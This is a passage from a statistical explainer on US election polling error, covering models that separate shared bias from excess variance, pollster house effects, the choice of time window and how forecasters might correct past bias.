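Heavy shading should also make polls scatter less. A pollster who gave the sample only half the weight would halve the poll's random error, cutting its variance to a quarter. Yet the variance of the standardised errors was well above 1, so other errors would have to be very large to offset such a reduction.

Walsh and colleagues tested for another error that all polls might share, caused by asking people to name one candidate even if they are unsure. If every voter had a 51% chance of voting for candidate A and told the pollster "A", the poll would show 100% for a candidate who would get 51%. In late October and on 1 November 2004, half the respondents in an online survey answered the usual question and half gave the probability that they would vote for each candidate. Kerry led by 1.2 points with the usual question and by 4.0 with probabilities, a difference that could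 easily be due to chance. Over three-quarters of the people who gave probabilities were certain of their choice, so the wording could have little effect. It might matter more in an election where many voters are unsure.

### A model that separates the two parts

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues separated shared error from scatter by comparing polls within each race. Their presidential data consist of 1,496 polls of 179 state races between 2000 and 2012, all completed in the last three weeks before the election. This cut-off may matter. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2022) warns that typical models of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between poll and election.

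The model has three lines:

*y* ~ Normal(*p*, *σ*²)

logit(*p*) = logit(*v*) + *α* + *βt*

*σ*² = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *τ*²

The first line treats a poll's result *y*, the Republican's share of the two-party vote, as a random draw from a bell curve with variance *σ*². The centre of the curve, *p*, is what polls of that race would show on average at that time.

The second line connects *p* with *v*, the Republican's two-party share of the vote. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and using it keeps *p* between 0 and 100%. The bias, *α* + *βt*, is the difference between the log odds in the average poll and in the vote. This is Martin and colleagues' measure *A*, applied to a race's polls as a group. *α* is the bias on election day, and *βt* lets the bias grow or shrink steadily with *t*, the time left until the election. All polls of a race share the same *α* and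 *β*.

The third line adds the excess variance, *τ*², to the usual sampling variance for *n* respondents. This excess, which also has one value per race, covers weighting, differences between pollsters' methods and anything else that makes polls disagree more than random samples of the same size would.

*Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the model, gives the example of a poll of 609 people in Tennessee that ended on 19 October 2012. Romney had 63.4% in the poll and 60.4% in the vote, an error of +3.0 points in share or +6 in margin. The standard error from sampling is 2.0 points, so chance could explain the miss. But if the other Tennessee polls indicated a bias of 0.05 on the log odds scale, the expected poll share *p* would be 61.6%. Then 1.2 points of the error would be shared by all the Tennessee polls, and the other 1.8 would come from sampling and excess variance.

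### Races with only a few polls

The data contain an average of about eight polls per race, and some races have only two. With so few polls, chance alone will make a race's polling average differ from the result, which looks like bias. In an earlier draft of the study, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues simulated unbiased random samples and subtracted the result from each race's polling average. The average size of the apparent bias was 0.5 percentage points of vote share.

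Their model reduces this problem by partial pooling. It assumes that the races' biases follow a bell curve, and estimates the centre and width of that curve from all the races together. It then pulls each race's estimated bias toward the centre, more strongly the fewer polls the race has.

A race's bias is estimated in the same way as the house effect of a pollster with few polls. For example, if biases have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across races and polls have a standard deviation of 2.2 points within a race, a race whose polls average 3 points too Republican gets an estimated bias of 1.4 points with two polls and 2.7 points with 20. When the researchers ran the final model on simulated unbiased polls, it gave an average absolute bias of 0.2 points, which is much better than 0.5.

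### How large the shared error was

The table gives the results for presidential polls in points of share, with the equivalent in points of margin.

| Measure | Polls, in share | Random sampling, in share | Polls, in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Average absolute bias | 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Average standard deviation within a race | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses extra weight. Nominal 95% intervals contained the result for only 88% of these polls, which is consistent with the root mean square error. An interval built for a typical error of 2.0 points extends 3.9 points either way, and if the actual standard deviation is 2.5 points, about 88% of errors will fall inside it.

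State presidential polls did much better than polls for other offices. The intervals contained the result in only 73% of Senate polls and 74% of polls for governor, where the average absolute bias was 2.1 and 2.3 points. The study became known for finding that real errors are about twice what the reported margins imply, but that figure combines all three offices. For presidential polls, errors were only 1.25 times what random sampling would produce. In a reply to a comment on *Survey Statistics*, one of the study's researchers agreed that treating the factor of two as a general rule is problematic. Because bias doesn't shrink as samples grow, a fixed multiple of the margin of error can't be right for both small and large polls. Intervals are still too narrow in more recent data. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, found that about 23% of 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025, including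 polls for the House of Representatives, missed by more than their theoretical margin.

A shared error of 1.2 points matters more when a forecaster averages several polls, because averaging reduces the scatter between polls but not the error they share. If biases follow a bell curve centred near zero, an average size of 1.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.5, or 3 points of margin. The scatter within a race has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, or 4.4 points of margin. The typical error in the average of *k* polls is then √(3² + 4.4²/*k*) points of margin.

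| Polls in the average | Typical error in margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 3.0 |

The first ten polls remove most of the error that averaging can remove. Another ninety improve the average by only 0.3 points.

Greater scatter among individual polls would not produce the same pattern. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues checked this by simulating unbiased polls with twice the variance of random samples. The real polls' averages still missed the election results by more than the simulated averages did, most clearly in races for senator and governor.

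Polls of different races in the same state also tended to favor the same party. The bias in a state's presidential polls had a correlation of 0.50 with the bias in its Senate polls in the same year, and 0.39 with the bias in its polls for governor. Polling too few of one party's voters would produce this pattern, because most people vote for the same party in both races. It wouldn't result from an error that affected only one candidate, such as supporters' reluctance to admit their choice.

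### Excess variance is harder to measure

The evidence for excess variance in presidential races is weaker than the evidence for shared error. A standard deviation of 2.2 points instead of 2.0 implies that *τ* is about 0.9 points, since 2.2² − 2.0² = 0.84. But the model doesn't allow *τ*² to fall below zero, so it tends to overestimate it. On simulated random samples, the model gave a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so this overestimation could explain about half of the apparent excess.

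The standard deviation also depends on the assumptions that the researchers made before looking at the data. It rises from 2.2 to 2.9 under one alternative assumption about how *τ* varies between races. The average absolute bias stays between 1.1 and 1.2 points under every assumption they tried.

A direct calculation in the earlier draft suggests even less excess variance. In races with at least four polls, the standard deviation of presidential polls was 1.9 points, the same as the draft's figure for random sampling. This is surprisingly low because weighting should have increased it. The possible explanations are the same as for the closely bunched national polls of 2012, including herding, in which pollsters adjust their results to match other polls. According to the draft, herding has less effect than the differences between surveys, because the average standard deviation for all offices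 was about 2.5 points. This reasoning holds for Senate and governor polls, but the lower presidential figure makes a larger herding effect more plausible in those races.

### An average without a direction

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues get the figure of 1.2 points by averaging the absolute values of the races' biases. Like candidate error, the figure therefore doesn't show which party the polls favoured, and a forecaster who subtracted 1.2 points from every Republican's share would be misusing it.

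Bon and colleagues fitted the same model jointly to 1,905 polls of 129 state races in the elections from 2004 to 2016, then averaged the estimated biases for each year. They included polls from the last 35 days before each election and dropped any race with fewer than five of these polls. The table compares their results for 2004, 2008 and 2012 with the average signed errors of the final-week national polls.

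| Year | State races: average absolute bias in share | The same in margin | National polls: average margin error, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| 2008 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| 2012 | 1.4 | 2.8 | +2.7 |

The shared error in state races grew modestly from one election to the next, and the direction of the national error changed. It is unlikely that the polls leaned toward Romney in almost every state in 2012, even though the state and national figures for that year nearly match. In Votemaster's comparison, the state polls that year had an average signed error of only 1.5 points of margin toward Romney. If the average size of the error was 2.8 points, errors toward Obama must have made up nearly a quarter of the total error. This calculation is rough because the two sources used different polls.

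In *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023) likened the direction of polling errors over a longer period to a coin flip. The polls understated support for the Democrat in 2000 and 2012 and for the Republican in 2016. The size of the shared error also varies. Bon and colleagues put it at 2.6 points of vote share in 2016, nearly twice the 2012 figure, and AAPOR (2022) found that the state-level error in 2020 was the highest in at least 20 years. State polls did fairly well in the elections from 2004 to 2012.

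### Adding undecided voters and pollsters

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues did not include pollsters' house effects in the bias, so their model counts them as scatter. Suppose two pollsters cover a race and, apart from random error, one is 3 points too Republican and the other 1 point too Democratic. Without a term for the pollster, the model estimates a shared bias of +1 and a scatter of 2 points on either side. With that term, it estimates biases of +3 and −1 for the individual polls, and the scatter disappears. As *Survey Statistics* explains, how much of a poll's error counts as bias therefore depends on what the model includes. The average bias for the race need not change, and in this example it is +1 in both cases.

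Bon and colleagues extended the model in this way and added a second term for undecided voters. Using two-party shares amounts to allocating the undecided in proportion to the candidates' support. Let *y* be the Republican's two-party share in a poll, *u* the share of voters who are undecided, and *θ* the fraction of the undecided who choose the Republican minus *y*. His corrected share is *y* + *uθ*. If a poll has Romney at 46%, Obama at 50% and 4% undecided, Romney's two-party share is 47.9%. If he wins only 23% of the undecided instead of 47.9%, *θ* is about −25 points and his corrected share is 0.04 × 25 = 1 point lower. The poll would overstate his share by that much even if everyone else's answers were accurate.

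The second line of the model becomes

logit(*p*) = logit(*v*) + *α* + *βt* − *γu* + *κ*

Here *u* is the estimated level of undecided voters in the state on election day, and *γ* measures how far those voters departed from a proportional split. The researchers estimated *γ* separately for 12 groups of races. They divided each of the four years into close states, states the Republican won by more than 6 points and states the Democrat won by more than 6 points. The last term, *κ*, is the pollster's effect, which they estimated for 39 pollsters with at least eight polls each.

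The table shows the average absolute bias from each source, in percentage points of vote share. These figures don't add up to the total because biases from different sources can offset each other.

| Year | Total | Undecided voters | Pollsters | Undecided on election day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.3% |
| 2008 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.8% |
| 2012 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.0% |
| 2016 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 5.5% |

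The totals for the first three years are slightly lower than in the simpler model. Splitting undecided voters evenly between the candidates, instead of in proportion, changes each total from 2004 to 2012 by at most 0.1 points.

Undecided voters seem to have mattered little in 2004 and 2008. The 2012 estimate, that 3.0% of voters caused an error of 1.0 point, is harder to believe. They would have had to depart from a proportional split by about 33 points, which in a tied state means dividing 83 to 17. The 2016 figures imply a split of about 88 to 12. Yet Kennedy and colleagues report that people who decided in the last week of that election favoured Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin, or about 65 to 35, and by 17 points in Florida and Pennsylvania. These late deciders made up about 13% of voters, so they could have shifted the result by a similar amount in total. But many of them must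 have named a candidate when pollsters called, so they were not undecided in the model's sense.

The undecided term is the only part of the model that can shift many states together in one year and not in others. If a turnout error affected all the Republican states in 2012, part of it could be absorbed into a large *γ* for those states and look like an effect of undecided voters. Bon and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis shows associations, not causes. They found the clearest effect for 2012 in states that Romney won easily, where undecided voters appeared to favour Obama. The effect may have been negligible in close states.

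The pollster column doesn't show that pollsters agreed more closely in 2012 than in 2004. Each pollster has one effect for all four elections, so the column can change only when the mix of pollsters working in each state changes. The column also averages the effects within each race before taking the absolute value, so the effects of a Republican-leaning and a Democratic-leaning pollster in the same state cancel out. The battleground comparison, which examined 2012 separately, found large differences between pollsters that year.

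### Pollster effects in points of margin

Bon and colleagues list the pollsters whose average effect was larger than half a point of vote share. The table shows some of them, with the estimates and approximate 95% intervals converted to margin. Positive figures are effects in the Republican's favour.

| Pollster | Effect in share | Effect in margin | 95% interval in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason-Dixon | +1.27 | +2.5 | +1.4 to +3.7 |
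| Strategic Vision | +1.27 | +2.5 | +1.3 to +3.8 |
| Gravis Marketing | +1.01 | +2.0 | +0.7 to +3.3 |
| Rasmussen | +0.95 | +1.9 | +1.0 to +2.8 |
| ARG | +0.61 | +1.2 | −0.2 to +2.6 |
| University of New Hampshire | −1.28 | −2.6 | −4.6 to −0.5 |

According to Bon and colleagues, PPP and YouGov arguably performed best, with 106 and 63 polls in the data. SurveyUSA does not appear in the list either, although in the battleground comparison it was the only firm with a significant bias in 2004, at −3.31 points of margin. A lasting bias in its methods should have shown up here too, so the 2004 result was probably chance or specific to that year.

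These estimates pool all the elections from 2004 to 2016, so they can't show how a firm performed in any single election. If a firm changed its methods, its pooled figure may not describe any of those years. Such a figure could be misleading for Gallup, for example, whose national polls were 3 points more Democratic than the average pollster's in 2008 but 2.2 points more Republican in 2012.

The estimates also leave out the error that a race's polls share. Rasmussen's +1.9 points is its lean after the model has accounted for the bias of each race, whereas its average of nearly +5 in the 2012 battlegrounds is its total error. Adding 1.9 points to the industry's average error in the national polls gives a rough estimate of Rasmussen's total error in those polls, +1.2 in 2008 and +4.6 in 2012. Its final national polls missed by +1.3 and +4.9. The match is closer than expected given the sampling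 error in two polls, but it shows how a pollster with the same lean in both years could look nearly unbiased in one and badly wrong in the other.

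## How many final days to count

When a researcher compares a poll with the vote, any change of opinion after the interviews counts as polling error. Using only polls from the last few days reduces this problem but leaves few polls. Of the polls that Tierney and Volfovsky collected from the last 100 days of campaigns, about 19% came from the final week and 43% from the final three weeks. At that rate, a state with ten polls would have about two from the final week.

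Researchers have settled on quite different cut-offs.

| Comparison | Cut-off before the election | Polls |
|---|---|---|
| Panagopoulos, national polls | 7 days | 19 in 2004, 20 in 2008, 21 in 2012 |
| Battleground-state comparison | 10 days | Each firm's last poll in each state |
| Walsh and colleagues | 14 days, and since 1 June | 704 and 1,857 |
| Shirani-Mehr and colleagues | 21 days | 1,496 presidential polls |
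| YouGov, 2012 state polls | 30 days | All polls by 14 firms |
| Bon and colleagues | 35 days | 1,905 |
| Votemaster, 2012 state polls | 36 days | Each firm's last poll in each state |
| Tierney and Volfovsky | 1 to 100 days | Varies with the cut-off |

The measured bias can depend on how many days are counted. The polls that Walsh and colleagues collected from the final two weeks hardly favoured either party. Across all their polls since June, the average Republican share was 0.03 points too high and the Democratic share 1.04 points too low, which overstated the Republican margin by 1.1 points. The polls from before the last two weeks must therefore have overstated it by about 1.7 points on average. Those earlier polls may have been biased, or voters may have moved toward the Democrats later. The mix of states and years also differs a little between the two periods.

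### Three models of opinion

Tierney and Volfovsky compare three ways of handling the time between a poll and the election. As before, *p* is the Republican's expected two-party share in polls of a race, *v* is his share of the vote, *α* is the bias on election day and *t* is the number of days until the election. All three models allow for sampling error and excess variance around *p*.

Static model: *p* = *v* + *α*

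Linear model: logit(*p*) = logit(*v*) + *α* + *βt*

Random-walk model: *p* = *θ*ₜ + *α*, where *θ*₀ = *v* and *θ*ₜ₊₁ ~ Normal(*θ*ₜ, *γ*²)

The static model assumes that opinion didn't change during the window, so the estimated bias is essentially the plain average of the polls' errors. The linear model, which Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used, lets the gap between polls and result grow or shrink at a constant rate *β*.

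In the random-walk model, *θ*ₜ is true opinion *t* days before the election. It moves up or down by a random amount each day, typically about *γ* points. Forecasters use similar models to predict opinion on election day. Tierney and Volfovsky already know the result, *v*, so they fix *θ*₀ at *v* and run the walk backwards from there.

Fixing the end of the walk determines how much each poll can reveal about the bias. A poll's error is

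*y* − *v* = *α* + (*θ*ₜ − *v*) + noise

The middle term is the change in opinion between the poll and the election. Daily changes add up, so the term's variance is *tγ*². If the noise has variance *σ*², the error has mean *α* and variance *σ*² + *tγ*². Older polls are therefore less informative, especially when opinion is volatile.

Two polls of the same race also share some of this movement. If one ended 2 days before the election and the other 20 days before, any change in the last 2 days affects both errors equally. Allowing for this overlap, the best estimate of *α* is a weighted average of the two errors. For polls with equal noise that ended *d* days apart, the weights are

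newer poll: (*σ*² + *dγ*²) / (2*σ*² + *dγ*²)

older poll: *σ*² / (2*σ*² + *dγ*²)

Suppose each poll interviewed about 625 people, so that *σ* is 2 points of share, and that the newer poll was 1 point too Republican and the older one 5 points too Republican. Then *d* is 18, and the table shows the results for different levels of volatility.

| Opinion | *γ*, points per day | Weight, 2 days out | Weight, 20 days out | Estimated bias | Standard error |
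|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 50% | 50% | +3.0 | 1.4 |
| Stable | 0.1 | 51% | 49% | +3.0 | 1.4 |
| Volatile | 0.5 | 68% | 32% | +2.3 | 1.8 |
| Very volatile | 1.0 | 85% | 15% | +1.6 | 2.3 |

When *γ* is zero, the random walk reduces to the static model. If opinion is stable, a poll from 20 days out is nearly as useful as one from the last weekend, so discarding it wastes information. The more volatile opinion is, the less the older poll counts and the less certain the estimate becomes. In the last row, the static model would still give a standard error of 1.4 points, although the true standard error of its plain average would be 2.9.

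With *γ* at 0.5, opinion typically moves 0.5 × √20, or 2.2 points, in 20 days. Even a hundred polls taken 20 days before the election would therefore leave a typical error of at least 2.2 points in the estimate of the bias.

The model estimates *γ* for each race from how the polls moved, so the researcher doesn't have to choose it. For races with few polls, the estimate also uses data from the other races. The starting assumption is that opinion rarely changes by more than 2 points in a day.

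### The best window differs between races

The same arithmetic roughly shows how long the window should be if a researcher simply averages the errors. The table gives the typical error in the estimated bias, in points of share, for a state with 10 polls in the last 100 days and for a state with 40. It uses the proportions in Tierney and Volfovsky's data and the same 2 points of noise per poll.

| Polls in the last 100 days | Opinion | Last 7 days | Last 21 days |
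|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stable (*γ* = 0.1) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Volatile (*γ* = 0.5) | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 40 | Stable (*γ* = 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 40 | Volatile (*γ* = 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.4 |

A week is clearly better than three only for the heavily polled state with volatile opinion. In the lightly polled state, three weeks is better or about as good, because the noise in only two polls outweighs any likely change of opinion. A single cut-off for every race, which nearly all the studies use, is therefore a compromise.

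### How the linear model can reverse the bias

Fitting a straight trend to account for changing opinion can give badly wrong results if opinion moved and then stopped. Suppose the Republican had 55% support until about two months before the election, then fell to 50% and stayed there, getting 50% of the vote. Five polls, ending 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 days before the election, all measured opinion exactly. Compared with the result, their errors are +5, +5, 0, 0 and 0 points.

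| Polls included | Static | Linear | Random walk (*γ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | +2.0 | −1.8 | +0.2 |

The true bias is zero. The static model includes the early polls' errors in its average and estimates +2. The linear model needs a steep line to fit the two early polls, and that line falls below zero by election day. Higher support for the Republican in the early polls therefore leads the model to estimate that polls understate his support. The random walk model can fit a fall that stops, so its estimate depends mostly on the three later polls.

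Tierney and Volfovsky found this pattern in Pennsylvania in 2008. Many early polls there showed strong support for McCain, and the polls swung widely over the last 100 days. With longer windows, the static model showed a significant bias toward McCain and the linear model a significant bias toward Obama, while the random-walk estimate hardly changed. The two simpler models' estimates of excess variance also rose, because these models treat movement they can't fit as scatter among the polls.

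Florida in 2016 was a milder case, in which opinion shifted late toward Trump and the last polls were fairly accurate. With a 10-day window, none of the three models estimated a clear polling bias. As the window widened to include more polls, the static and linear models assigned an increasing probability to the polls having overstated Clinton's support, while the random walk model still gave most of the weight to the late polls.

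### Sixty cut-offs

These examples come from a larger test. Tierney and Volfovsky used state polls from the presidential elections of 2004 to 2020 and Senate polls from 1992 to 2020. They fitted each model 60 times, once for each cut-off from 1 to 50 days and then for every fifth day up to 100.

In the version published in 2024, changing the cut-off changed which candidate the polls seemed to favour in 67 of 221 presidential contests (30%) with the linear model and in 17% with the random walk. Many of these reversals may be trivial, since an estimate near zero can change sign after a small revision. But a researcher who wants to say which way the polls leaned in a particular state should check more than one cut-off, whichever model they use.

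Tierney and Volfovsky then compared how much each model's estimates changed across cut-offs from 14 to 28 days. The linear model's estimates varied more than the random walk's in 75% of presidential races and 82% of Senate races. The random walk's greater stability is an advantage, but stable estimates can still be wrong, since a model that always put the bias at zero would also be perfectly stable.

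Tierney and Volfovsky also conclude that the linear model's errors are about 10% too extreme in presidential races and 25% in Senate races. The presidential figure comes from regressing one model's estimates on the other's. In the simplest version, in points of share,

linear estimate = 0.28 + 1.13 × random-walk estimate

The constant matters as well as the slope. A random-walk estimate of +1 corresponds to a linear estimate of +1.4, but −1 corresponds to −0.8. For biases as small as those of 2004 to 2012, the linear model's estimates therefore tend to be slightly more Republican rather than more extreme in both directions. The slope matters more than the constant for large Democratic biases like those of 2016 and 2020, when the polls overstated the Democrat by about 2 points according to the random-walk model.

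The regression shows that the models' bias estimates differ, but not which model is right, because nobody knows the true bias in any race. Tierney and Volfovsky prefer the random walk because they consider it a more realistic description of opinion than a straight line. That is plausible, but the random-walk model also makes simplifying assumptions. It uses one value of *γ* for the whole window, so it treats a quiet week as equally volatile as the week of a debate. It also assumes that undecided voters split in proportion to the candidates' support and that all polls of a race have the same bias.

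The choice of model makes little difference to averages over many races. If the linear model's average absolute bias of 1.2 points for state presidential polls is 10% too high, the corrected figure is about 1.1 points, or 2.2 points on the margin between the candidates. The choice affects excess variance more. The linear model implies an excess margin of error two to three times as large as the random walk model's, which is another reason to doubt that state presidential polls varied much more than random samples would.

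The random walk's *α* is in points of vote share, which makes it easier to apply past biases to a new election. In the linear model, the same *α* means a smaller error in a lopsided state than in a close one, so a forecaster can't convert it exactly to points without knowing the result.

### Average error barely changes in the last month

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues calculated the root mean square error of their 7,040 state polls for each seven-day period in the last 100 days of campaigns. Early polls were less accurate, but the error was about the same one month before the election as one week before. If voters often changed their minds late in the campaign, the error should have fallen during those weeks, so the researchers concluded that changing opinion probably did not drive the errors of the final weeks. Their main results were also similar when they left the time trend out of the model.

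Bon and colleagues' version of the linear model allows a related check, because it gives both the average bias over the last 35 days and the bias on election day. If opinion had mostly been moving toward the result over that period, the bias on election day should be clearly smaller than the average.

| Year | Average absolute bias over 35 days, in share | On election day, in share |
|---|---|---|
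| 2004 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2008 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2012 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2016 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

AAPOR's *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2022) similarly found that the average error in 2020 was nearly identical in the last two weeks, the last week and the last three days. Among other studies, Panagopoulos lists two that found polls growing more accurate as election day approached and four that found no significant relationship.

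A flat average is compatible with real movement in places like Pennsylvania. Random error and bias make up most of a poll's error, and independent errors combine through their squares, so a moderate amount of movement adds very little. Suppose state polls one week out have a typical error of 2.5 points of share. Suppose too that in each race opinion had typically moved by 1 point of share, or 2 points of margin, over the previous three weeks. The typical error a month out would then be

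√(2.5² + 1²) = 2.7 points

An increase of 0.2 points would be hard to see in a chart of weekly averages, but a 2-point shift in the margin is nearly as large as the average bias researchers are trying to measure. Some races will have moved much more than 2 points and others hardly at all.

Part of the disagreement also arises because the two sides studied different periods. The linear model fails most badly over windows of up to 100 days, whereas Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used only the last 21. The flat stretch covers only about the last month. For an average over many states, any cut-off from one to five weeks should therefore give a similar answer. For a single state, researchers should check how its polls moved before using a window longer than a week or two.

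### A swing after the last interview

None of these models can separate polling bias from a change in voters' preferences after the last interviews. If every poll of a race is 2 points more Republican than the result, the polls may have been biased by 2 points, or they may have been accurate before a 2-point swing to the Democrat. The published figures would be the same in both cases. Some people attribute the 2012 error to a late swing of this kind, toward Obama.

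The random-walk model divides such an error between bias and late movement, but the division comes from its assumptions. Suppose biases vary between races with a standard deviation of 1.5 points of share, and a race has so many polls from two days before the election that their noise averages out. The model then attributes a fraction 1.5²/(1.5² + 2*γ*²) of their shared error to bias, which is 99% if *γ* is 0.1 and 82% if it is 0.5. Since *γ* reflects how opinion moved earlier in the campaign, it can't be used to detect unusual movement in the last weekend.

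Before the last interview, supporters of a candidate who is doing badly may become less willing to answer polls. The polls would then move although nobody had changed their mind, and the model's random walk would wrongly count that movement as a change of opinion.

Walsh and colleagues go further, arguing that no research design they know of could confirm or refute a pollster's defence that the poll was right when it was taken, because nobody can observe the current state of opinion. That is true if the only data are published poll results, but a pollster can also interview the same people again after the election. Suppose a final poll showed a tie and the Democrat won by 4 points. If the respondents report having voted for the Democrat by 4 points, they changed their minds. If they still split evenly, the sample contained too many Republican voters. The second interview would also identify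 people who passed the likely-voter screen but didn't vote. The test is imperfect because some people will refuse a second interview and others will misreport their vote.

Extra questions before the election can also help, but they may leave the same ambiguity. In October 2016, about 20% of respondents in two national surveys named neither Trump nor Clinton. In *Understanding the 2016 US Presidential Polls*, Enns, Lagodny and Schuldt (2017) guessed how these people would vote from a question asking which candidate they found more truthful, if they had to choose. Among people who answered both questions, the candidate they found more truthful matched their stated vote 97.5% of the time in the online survey and 94.1% in the telephone survey. Using the truthfulness question for the whole sample brought Trump's share to within 1 point of his share of the two-party vote. More than 90% of the online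 respondents had answered by 15 October, over three weeks before the election.

This suggests that some of Trump's apparent late gain was already there in October. Enns and colleagues call these people "hidden" Trump supporters but acknowledge that they can't rule out late deciders who were already leaning his way.

The choice of window affected this dispute as well. AAPOR's review of the 2016 polls looked for hidden supporters by checking whether state polls understated Trump more than Republican Senate candidates. It used polls from the last two weeks and found no such pattern. Enns and colleagues used polls from earlier in October and found the pattern in 10 of 14 states. That is fairly weak evidence, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. If the pattern was real, some voters may have hidden their support for Trump until the last two weeks, or they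 may not have decided to vote for him until then.

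## What bias estimates imply for forecasters

On the eve of an election, a forecaster has the final polls and a record of errors in earlier polls, but cannot know this year's error. The forecaster can average the polls and rely on opposite biases to cancel, subtract the bias that polls showed in the previous election, or leave the estimate unchanged and assign it more uncertainty.

### Averaging the polls

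The 2015 battleground study compares pollsters and also presents a pooling model, which estimates a candidate's two-party share in each state every day from three sources. The first is national polls, which the model converts to a state estimate using the relationship between state and national votes since 1980. The second is new polls of the state. The third is the model's own estimate from the day before, with its sample size cut by 1% because opinion may have changed.

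The model weights each source almost exactly by its effective sample size, meaning the number of randomly chosen voters needed for an equally precise estimate. These were the model's figures for Ohio on the eve of the 2012 election.

| Source | Romney's two-party share | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| National polls | 51.18% | 75 |
| One new Ohio poll | 49.48% | 1,316 |
| Previous day's estimate | 48.91% | 29,659 |
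| Combined | 48.94% | 31,050 |

(75 × 51.18 + 1,316 × 49.48 + 29,659 × 48.91) / 31,050 = 48.94%

A random sample of 31,050 people has a margin of error of about ±0.56 points. Romney received 48.49%, so the Ohio estimate was within its margin.

The model did worse elsewhere, missing by more than its margin of error in 4 of the 11 battleground states (Colorado, Michigan, Nevada and New Hampshire). In Michigan it missed by about twice the margin. If the margins were right and the errors in each state were independent, four or more such misses would happen in about one election in 650.

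The margins were too small partly because the model discounts old polls very slowly. A poll from 100 days earlier keeps 37% of its weight (0.99¹⁰⁰). The model also counts many national interviews repeatedly, because yesterday's estimate already contains most of the national polls that enter again today. It makes no allowance for error that all the polls share. If that error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Ohio's margin of error should have been about ±3 points, five times the model's figure.

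The study uses a 1% daily cut because it keeps the margin of error small. With a 50% cut, the average margin across all states would have been 11 points instead of 2.1, but the model would still have been wrong about only two states in 2012. A margin of error should match the actual errors, so a small margin is not a reason to prefer a method.

Calling winners is an easier test, and the model got all but one or two states right in each of the three elections. In 2012 the polls understated support for Obama, who was already ahead, so a forecaster who trusted them still picked the right winner. The Ohio estimate had Obama ahead by 2.1 points. If the polls had instead overstated his lead by 3.0 points, the size of that year's average national error, Romney would have carried the state.

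Averaging polls reduces error much more in some years than in others. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), AAPOR's official review, applied the same rules to polls from the last two weeks of every presidential election since 2000. In 2008 the typical national poll missed the margin by 2.2 points, but the average of the polls missed by only 0.1. In 2024 the typical poll missed by 2.6 points and the average by 2.5. Averaging also removed little of the error in 2012.

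A forecaster can't tell from close agreement among the polls whether a year's polling bias is large or small. In the 2024 battleground states, polls varied around their state's average with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020. Pasek and colleagues tested for herding and found no evidence of it. They think the spread narrowed because more pollsters weighted by party or past vote. Even so, 28 late polls of Arizona overstated Kamala Harris's margin against Donald Trump by 3.3 points on average. If those polls had a typical spread, the standard error of their average would be only 0.4 points.

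### Subtracting last time's bias

If polls were 3 points too Republican at the last election, a forecaster might take 3 points off the Republican's margin this time. The table shows how well this rule would have worked on the errors that Pasek and colleagues report, with the signs reversed so that positive means too Republican. It starts with 2000, when the average error was +3.3 points in national polls and +1.7 in state polls.

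| Year | National polls | National, after subtracting the previous error | State polls | State, after subtracting the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | −1.4 | −4.7 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| 2008 | +0.1 | +1.5 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| 2012 | +3.0 | +2.9 | +1.9 | +2.1 |
| 2016 | −1.0 | −4.0 | −3.3 | −5.2 |
| 2020 | −3.7 | −2.7 | −4.0 | −0.7 |
| 2024 | −2.5 | +1.2 | −2.6 | +1.4 |
| Average size | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

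The rule would have increased the average national error and left the average state error unchanged. Nearly all its gains came in 2020 and 2024, when Trump was the Republican candidate for the second and third time. In 2016 it would have quadrupled the national error.

A little algebra shows how much persistence the rule needs. Suppose errors average zero over many elections, have variance *σ*², and have a correlation of *ρ* from one election to the next. Subtracting the previous error leaves a variance of

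2(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²

which is smaller than *σ*² only if *ρ* is above one half. The best policy is to subtract the fraction *ρ* of the last error. Regressing each error in the table on the one before gives a fraction of about 0.15 for national polls and 0.44 for state polls. Both have standard errors of about 0.4, so six elections can't distinguish no persistence from a good deal of it. Subtracting half the previous error would have lowered the average state error from 2.2 to 1.9 points and raised the national one from 2.0 to 2.2.

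The size of the bias to subtract is also uncertain. Pasek and colleagues note that earlier AAPOR reports put the national error in 2000 at 1.1 points rather than 3.3, mainly because those reports counted only the final polls from a limited set. A forecaster in 2004 who used the 3.3-point figure would have made a correction three times as large as one who used the 1.1-point figure.

Pennsylvania provides a sharper example. Yost (2021), in *Assessing the 2020 Pennsylvania Election Polls*, examined polls from the last three weeks of four campaigns. They overstated the Republican's margin by 1.18 points in both 2008 and 2012, so the correction would have worked perfectly in 2012. In 2016 they understated Trump's margin by 4.50 points, and the same correction would have made matters worse:

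−4.50 − 1.18 = −5.68

The correction would have failed in Pennsylvania only in 2016, the year the polls there had the wrong candidate ahead. It would have increased Hillary Clinton's average lead from 3.8 points to 5.0, and Trump won the state by 0.7. In 2020 it would have helped again, cutting the error from 2.97 points to 1.53.

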